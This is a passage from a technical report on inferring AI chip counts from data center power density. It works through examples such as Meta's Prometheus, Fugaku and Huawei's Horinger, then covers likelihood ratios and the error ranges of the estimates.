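| Gross floor area | 100,000 m² | 1.4 kW/m² (130 W/ft²) |
| Plot, with AUH6's ratio of building to land | 40,000 m² | 3.5 kW/m² (325 W/ft²) |

The site is therefore either slightly less dense than the median American data center or slightly denser than Abilene. The higher value is more plausible, because if the whole 100,000 m² were floor, Ajman would have 37% less IT power per square meter than AUH6 (own arithmetic), even though AUH6 is air-cooled and Khazna designed Ajman for liquid cooling. Measuring the roof on a recent image would show which value is correct. Either value is a design density until the building is in service.

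### Prometheus and the problem of averages

A site's average megawatts per floor area can hide dense buildings, as at Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, which began as a conventional data center. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes the cluster as now a mix of traditional buildings, halls leased from the developers QTS and Vantage, and weatherproof tents with aluminum frames, spread over the length of a business park.

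On Meta's own campus, Measured AI counts five traditional buildings with 2.5 million ft² and seven tents with 1.3 million ft². The site used 521,217 MWh in 2024, an average of about 59 MW, which implies a capacity of 102 to 124 MW at a conventional load factor. A 200 MW gas plant supplies six of the tents, or about 33 MW each. The floor area of a tent is less clear. Measured AI's total gives an average of 186,000 ft², but the city permits in Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase of the AI Boom* give about 125,000 ft² for each of five tents. The densities in the table are this report's own calculations.

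| Part of the campus | Facility power | Gross floor area | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five traditional buildings, 2024 | 102–124 MW | 232,000 m² | 0.44–0.53 kW/m² (41–50 W/ft²) |
| One tent | 33 MW | 11,600–17,300 m² | 1.9–2.9 kW/m² (179–267 W/ft²) |
| Traditional buildings and tents together | 302–324 MW | 353,000 m² | 0.86–0.92 kW/m² (80–85 W/ft²) |

The combined density is well below that of an average cloud building, although the tents hold some of the newest accelerators. The combined density may be higher now, because the electricity figure predates Meta's recent AI halls. The 2024 value for the traditional buildings is also too low if some of them weren't yet running. On their own, the tents fall below the higher threshold and may or may not reach the lower one. The leased halls can't be compared without their floor areas.

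Several of the usual records are also missing for the tents. Their gas plant has no connection to the grid, according to Measured AI, so its output won't appear in utility records. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that the tents have no backup diesel generators to count. Counting the gas plant's main generating units would instead overstate the tents' power. They total about 307.5 MW because they include spares, but the plant's permit limits output to 200 MW. Dividing 307.5 MW among six tents of 125,000 ft² each gives 4.4 kW/m² (410 W/ft²; own arithmetic), well above the figure for Abilene.

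Infrared video was much more informative. On August 31, 2026, a drone recorded bright roof vents on four of the six tents and dark vents on the other two. Generating units rated at a combined 138.8 MW were running. That is 69% of the plant's 200 MW, close to the 67% of tents with bright vents. The video shows which tents were running and roughly how much power they had, but Epoch AI had to infer the chip type from other evidence.

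Power totals for the whole cluster also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI once expected Prometheus to exceed 1,360 MW by late 2026, but now projects 676 MW of IT power for the end of November. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, that is 811 to 946 MW of facility power (own arithmetic).

### Supercomputers

Scientific supercomputers can also draw many megawatts per floor area because, like AI clusters, they pack closely connected processors into dense racks. Fugaku, a supercomputer at the research institute RIKEN in Kobe, Japan, has 158,976 processors in 432 racks, according to Arm, which designed the processors' architecture. The processors are general-purpose, and the machine has no separate accelerators.

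RIKEN (2025) gives the power supply as 18 MW, and up to 35 MW. RIKEN also gives the computer building's total floor area as about 10,500 m², so the density is 1.7 kW/m² (159 W/ft²) at 18 MW and 3.3 kW/m² (310 W/ft²) at 35 MW (own arithmetic). The higher figure is closer to the definition of capacity, and it makes the building slightly denser than Abilene.

The building has only about 24 m² of floor per rack, compared with 64 m² at Abilene (own arithmetic). One reason is that the chillers are in a separate building with 2,100 m² of floor, although RIKEN places electrical and other cooling equipment on the second floor of the computer building. Including the chiller building lowers the density to 2.8 kW/m² (258 W/ft²; own arithmetic), which is below the higher threshold but above the lower one.

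A building's owner is usually the best sign that it houses a supercomputer. Public research institutes tend to publish their machines' specifications, and the largest machines appear in international rankings. But the distinction between scientific supercomputers and AI systems is becoming less clear. RIKEN is developing Fugaku's successor with Fujitsu and NVIDIA as a combined platform for AI and scientific computing, according to insideHPC's *RIKEN Teams with Fujitsu and NVIDIA on FugakuNEXT HPC-AI Platform* (2025), so a high reading for that machine might correctly indicate AI accelerators.

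### Dense conventional computing

Intel converted a 5,000 ft² (465 m²) chip plant into a data center for designing and testing chips. It holds ordinary servers in racks of up to 43 kW, and outside air cools them for all but at most 39 hours a year. Intel reports densities of 1,100 W/ft² (11.8 kW/m²) for cooling and 1,300 W/ft² (14.0 kW/m²) for electrical power. If the electrical figure is compared directly with building power density at Abilene, one of the world's largest AI sites, Intel's servers look more than four times as dense (own arithmetic).

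The comparison is wrong because Intel's figures almost certainly cover only the room with the racks, while Abilene's covers the whole building. The table puts both sites on the same basis. For Intel, it treats cooling density as IT power and adds 0.45 m² of other floor per kilowatt, as in the corrected whole-building formula. For Abilene, it uses the earlier estimate that racks and their aisles cover 18% of the floor. All values except Intel's published density and the conversion to metric units are this report's own rough calculations.

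| Basis | Intel | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| IT power over data-hall area | 11.8 kW/m² (1,100 W/ft²) | 13.0 kW/m² (1,204 W/ft²) |
| Facility power over gross floor area | 2.2 kW/m² (205 W/ft²) | 3.3 kW/m² (303 W/ft²) |

Intel's servers are then somewhat less dense than Abilene's accelerators on either basis. If the room had a building to itself, its density would still exceed the lower threshold. An analyst who sees a density far above 7 kW/m² (650 W/ft²) should check whether it refers to a hall rather than a whole building, since the densest AI building design in the earlier comparison doesn't exceed that figure.

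Large cloud sites can also give a falsely high reading. Measured AI puts Google's four campuses in central Ohio at about 1 GW, roughly half of it for AI and the rest for services such as Search and Gmail. Their buildings have about 3.8 million ft² (351,000 m²) of floor area, including four still under construction. The average is 2.9 kW/m² (265 W/ft²; own arithmetic), more than five times the 2024 value for Meta's traditional buildings across the road from one of the campuses. If Google houses its ordinary servers in the same type of building as its TPUs, power density can't distinguish the two.

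Khazna's AUH6 may be another example. It would have about 2.2 kW/m² (207 W/ft²) at a peak PUE of 1.4 (own arithmetic), which is above the lower threshold. Khazna built it for racks of 17.5 kW but runs its Abu Dhabi sites at roughly 8 kW per rack on average, which suggests mostly ordinary servers. Much of the building's capacity may therefore be unused, which an electricity bill would help to show.

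Bitcoin mining halls also give high readings because they are filled with specialized chips that run almost continuously. Guidi and colleagues excluded mines from their sample because other researchers had already studied them, so the estimated false-positive rate of 6.5% doesn't cover mines. At a base rate of one AI building in ten, the probability that a flagged building is an AI building would fall from 46% to 32% if 50 of 1,000 candidate buildings were mines and all 50 exceeded the higher threshold (own arithmetic). A lack of backup generators may indicate a mine, because miners can tolerate outages, but the Prometheus tents don't have backup generators either. Company records are probably a more reliable way to identify mines.

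### How these errors will change

Low readings caused by air cooling should become less common in new buildings. Meta's later rack design for the GB300 puts all 72 GPUs in one rack and needs no separate cooling racks where the hall has liquid cooling. Amazon's design may be changing too, since Epoch AI reports cooling units beside New Carlisle's Buildings 17 and 18, which are newer than the first seven.

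Liquid cooling raises power density less in converted buildings, because it doesn't enlarge their electrical supply. An old hall with new racks will keep its low density for as long as its owner uses it, and partial conversions will probably remain the hardest cases. Some operators may also disguise a site, so a low reading is weaker evidence that accelerators are absent wherever someone has a motive to hide them.

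High readings from ordinary buildings will probably become more common. Guidi and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs projection that average density will rise by about 9% by 2027. If the density of ordinary buildings rose by that much and its spread stayed the same, the share above Abilene's density would grow from 6.5% to 9%. The probability that a flagged building is an AI building would then fall from 46% to 38% at a base rate of one in ten (own arithmetic). This may overstate the change, since the projection attributes the rise to AI. However, a cloud company that adopts a denser standard design could have a much larger effect locally.

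An analyst could raise the threshold as AI buildings also become denser. Even after the projected rise, only about 0.5% of ordinary buildings would exceed 5.9 kW/m² (546 W/ft²), the lower estimate for Abilene's Building 9 (own arithmetic). But a threshold that high would miss Abilene's first eight buildings, Amazon's seven at New Carlisle and all the tents at Prometheus.

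## From power density to an estimate of accelerators

A high power density can suggest that a building holds accelerators, but total IT power determines how many it can run. If two buildings have the same density and are filled with the same accelerators, one with 100 MW of IT power holds five times as many as one with 20 MW. The analyst therefore needs to estimate both the probability that a building is an AI building and the number of accelerators it would hold if it is one.

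### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI converts IT power into a number of chips with this formula:

chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum draw of one accelerator. Server overhead is the power of a whole AI server divided by the power of its accelerators, so it covers the server's processors, memory and networking. IT overhead is the factor of 1.14 used in the Abilene calculation. For NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, the two overheads multiply to 1.74.

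NVIDIA lists a maximum power of 700 W for an H100, and SemiAnalysis lists 1,200 W for each GPU in a GB200 rack. For each chip, the table assumes 100 MW of IT power devoted to that chip alone. Computing capacity is in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit performance. We calculated the totals in the last three rows.

| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power | 700 W | 1,200 W |
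| 8-bit operations per second per chip | 1,979 trillion | 5,000 trillion |
| Power per chip with both overheads | 1,218 W | 2,088 W |
| Accelerators in 100 MW | 82,100 | 47,900 |
| Computing capacity | 82,100 H100e | 121,000 H100e |

With GB200s, the building holds 42% fewer accelerators but has 47% more computing capacity. Its megawatts per floor area are the same in both cases.

The H100 count is less certain because the factor of 1.74 comes from GB200 servers. 100 MW would power about 83,000 H100s using Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 MW for 5,000, or 100,000 using Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb of 10 MW for 10,000 (own arithmetic).

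For an Abilene building with 103 MW of IT power, the formula gives about 49,300 GPUs (own arithmetic). This is close to the 50,000 that Crusoe reported, but the power figure also comes from Crusoe.

NVIDIA's data sheets can cause twofold errors in two ways. First, the performance figures usually assume sparsity, a technique that skips some calculations and doubles the advertised speed. NVIDIA lists 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for a GB200 rack, or 10,000 trillion per GPU, and an analyst has to halve both figures to remove this assumption. An analyst who halves only the H100's figure would count a GB200 GPU as five H100s instead of 2.5. Second, "GB200" refers to a module with two GPUs, so the number of modules is half the number of accelerators.

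### Inferring the type of chip

Owners often don't disclose which chips a building contains. In those cases, Epoch AI looks at what the owner was buying shortly before the building opened, assuming that chips enter service about one quarter after their sale. For a Google data center operating in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v7. For a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes NVIDIA's B200, the GPU in the GB200. The relevant purchases are those of the chips' owner, even if another company uses the chips, so at Abilene they are Oracle's rather than OpenAI's.

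The opening date can change the result a great deal. Epoch AI estimates 79 MW of IT power for each of the three buildings at Google's site in Omaha, but very different computing capacities (differences between site totals; own arithmetic):

| Building | Operational | Added computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 H100e |

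Epoch AI estimates that Building 3 has 2.8 times the computing capacity of Building 1 on the same power. Nobody outside Google has confirmed which chips the buildings contain, so the estimate depends on Epoch AI's assumptions about what Google was installing when each one opened. If an opening date is wrong by a few months, Epoch AI could have assumed the wrong chip generation.

Purchase records are also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (78%, own arithmetic) to an owner. Even a complete record would show who bought the chips but not where they are.

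Epoch AI derives its estimate of xAI's chips, and part of its estimate of Amazon's, from its analysis of their data centers. Using those totals to infer what the same data centers contain would be circular, so Epoch AI relies only on the parts of its ownership data that are independent of that analysis.

### Similar power, different computing capacity

Huawei's campus in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, shows how much the type of chip matters. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from the cooling equipment that four buildings, three of them running, have 286 MW of IT power capacity. From Huawei's chip sales and a four-month lag, they infer about 105,000 Ascend 910C accelerators and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, and the total is about 81,000 H100e.

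Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists 170 MW for the running buildings, out of a full capacity of 286 MW. The gap is partly due to the fourth building, which isn't running, and partly due to empty racks. Epoch AI accounts for the empty racks by multiplying each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of occupied racks in the area. Using the full 286 MW would overstate the power of the installed computers by 68% (own arithmetic).

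Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers another site in Inner Mongolia with Ascend chips. The table compares the two sites with Omaha and Colossus 2, which has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity. The last column and Colossus 2's total are this report's own calculations.

| Site | Main chips | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |
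| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | 560 |
| Google Omaha | TPUs of several generations | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | 840 |
| Colossus 2 | NVIDIA GPUs | 946 MW | 1.13 million H100e | 1,200 |

The VNET site has 7% less power than Omaha but 38% less computing capacity. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power and 7% of its computing capacity. The Horinger comparison agrees with a SemiAnalysis estimate, cited in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, that NVIDIA's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's.

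Buildings that open later don't always provide more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger in 2028, with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per megawatt (own arithmetic). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that peak operations per second leave out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is, so the new chip isn't necessarily worse.

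### What supports the presence of accelerators

Cooling provided the main evidence at Horinger. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the North zone, one roof had three cooling towers and several small chillers, and a neighboring building had no visible cooling. Roofs in the South zone had many more cooling units. Because the buildings have about the same floor area, the difference in cooling implies different power densities. The equipment had not changed for at least six months, so unfinished installation is unlikely to explain the difference. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably doesn't house powerful AI chips and left it out.

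Liquid cooling at the racks also points to accelerators, but a site without a cooling tower can still have them. For sites with no cooling tower or water supply, Supermicro's *datasheet SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* (2025) lists 180 kW and 240 kW cooling units that transfer the heat to the air, as in Meta's air-cooled halls.

Documents can show what a building is for. Permit applications may name the owner and include floor plans, and a plan with liquid cooling pipes to every row of racks would be good evidence of accelerators. VNET has described its Ulanqab campus as oriented toward large language models, and Huawei's documents indicate that Horinger has servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Such statements suggest that a site has accelerators, but not how many. A lease of a whole building to an AI developer would be stronger evidence, although Epoch AI notes that these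 arrangements are often secret and may cover only part of a site.

Chip orders can indicate how many accelerators a site will have, but those accelerators may not account for all of its power. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, citing Bloomberg, describes a possible order for a planned gigawatt-scale project in Inner Mongolia. At Horinger's average of about 1.5 kW per chip, 160,000 chips would use 240 MW, roughly a quarter of a gigawatt (own arithmetic).

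Total sales set an upper limit on any estimate. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger is 11% of that total, a plausible share for one of the company's largest sites.

### Combining two pieces of evidence

Evidence is useful to the extent that it is more common among AI buildings than among others. The ratio of the two frequencies is called the likelihood ratio, and two independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplication:

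final odds = starting odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

A hypothetical new single-storey building with 130 MW of facility power and 40,000 m² of floor has a density of 3.25 kW/m² (302 W/ft²). If half of comparable new buildings are AI buildings, the starting odds are 1 to 1. If the power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, the density curves used earlier imply that this reading is 2.4 times as common among AI buildings as among the mostly older data centers in Guidi and colleagues' sample. If the comparison is instead with new cloud buildings, and their median density is 2.5 kW/m² (232 W/ft²), the ratio is only 1.1.

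The analyst then finds a permit that describes liquid cooling for the racks. If we assume that 60% of AI buildings and 10% of other large data centers have such a permit, the likelihood ratio is 6. We calculated all the probabilities in the table ourselves.

| Evidence | Compared with older cloud buildings | Compared with new cloud buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 50% | 50% |
| Density | 71% | 53% |
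| Density and permit | 94% | 87% |
| Density and permit, with the permit wrongly counted twice | 99% | 98% |

The last row shows the effect of counting a news article that repeats the permit as a separate source. Compared with new cloud buildings, the apparent chance of error falls from 13% to 2%, although the analyst has learned nothing new. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect combining independent methods to improve the chance of detection. The simplest way to check whether sources are independent is to trace each claim to its original document.

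Physical evidence can overlap as well. If the analyst estimated the power by counting chillers, the density already reflects the amount of cooling, so cooling can't count as a second piece of evidence. The permit isn't fully independent of density either, since dense cloud halls are more likely than sparse ones to need liquid cooling, so its true likelihood ratio is probably below 6.

Sources may also support different parts of the conclusion. Xataka reports that Horinger has a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators, and the cooling model gives 286 MW. All three figures support the estimate of electrical capacity, but none shows which chips are there.

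### Carrying the errors through

For the hypothetical building, a peak PUE of 1.3 gives 100 MW of IT power, while 1.2 gives 108 MW and 1.4 gives 93 MW. The PUE affects the chip count because the calculation starts from facility power. If it started from IT power, the PUE would affect the density instead.

The ranges below use a combined error factor of 1.41 (own arithmetic), based on largest errors of a factor of 1.4 in power and 1.08 in PUE. It is calculated by squaring the logarithms of the two factors, adding them, taking the square root and exponentiating the result. Multiplying the factors directly would give 1.51, but independent errors seldom both reach their extremes in the same direction. The PUE therefore adds almost nothing to the uncertainty in power.

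| Chip | Accelerators | 80% range | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 48,000 | 34,000–68,000 | 86,000–171,000 H100e |
| H100 | 82,000 | 58,000–116,000 | 58,000–116,000 H100e |

If the analyst can't tell which of the two chips the building holds, the range is 34,000 to 116,000 accelerators. The upper end is 3.4 times the lower, compared with two times when the chip is known. If the chips are like those at Horinger, the central estimate of computing capacity is only about 48,000 H100e (own arithmetic). A wide range is normal even for a closely studied site. Cottier and Bye's 90% interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

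These figures assume that the racks are full and that all IT power goes to accelerators. At Horinger's occupancy of 76%, the central estimate for GB200s would fall to about 36,000. A building that also runs cloud services would hold even fewer accelerators.

The analyst should not multiply the accelerator count by the probability that the building is used for AI. If there is a 50% chance that a building holds 48,000 accelerators, and it might hold almost none if it is a cloud building, then an estimate of 24,000 would probably be far off in either case.

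### A model finding

Suppose the owner of the hypothetical building was buying mostly GB200s in the quarter before it opened. A finding could then read:

On August 20, 2026, the building had about 3.25 kW of facility power capacity per square meter of gross floor area (302 W/ft²), with an 80% range of 2.3 to 4.6 kW/m² (216 to 423 W/ft²). The capacity of 130 MW comes from a March 2026 air permit for backup generators, all of which are in place in an image from August 20. The floor area of 40,000 m² comes from the building plans and matches the roof in the same image. The probability that this is an AI building is 87% to 94%, assuming that half of comparable new buildings are, and most of that confidence comes from a permit for liquid cooling rather than the density. If it is an AI building with full racks, it holds about 48,000 GB200 GPUs, with an 80% range of 34,000 to 68,000 and a computing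 capacity of 86,000 to 171,000 H100e. The chip type is inferred from the owner's purchases, and if the owner installed H100s instead, the range is 58,000 to 116,000. No direct evidence confirms the number installed. A lease to an AI developer would raise the probability that this is an AI building, and a lease to an ordinary cloud tenant would lower it. An average draw of 81 to 98 MW would fit AI training, while 62 to 75 MW would fit ordinary servers or partly empty AI halls. A chip order for this site would replace the inferred chip type, and evidence of spare generators or a second power supply would change both the density and the count.
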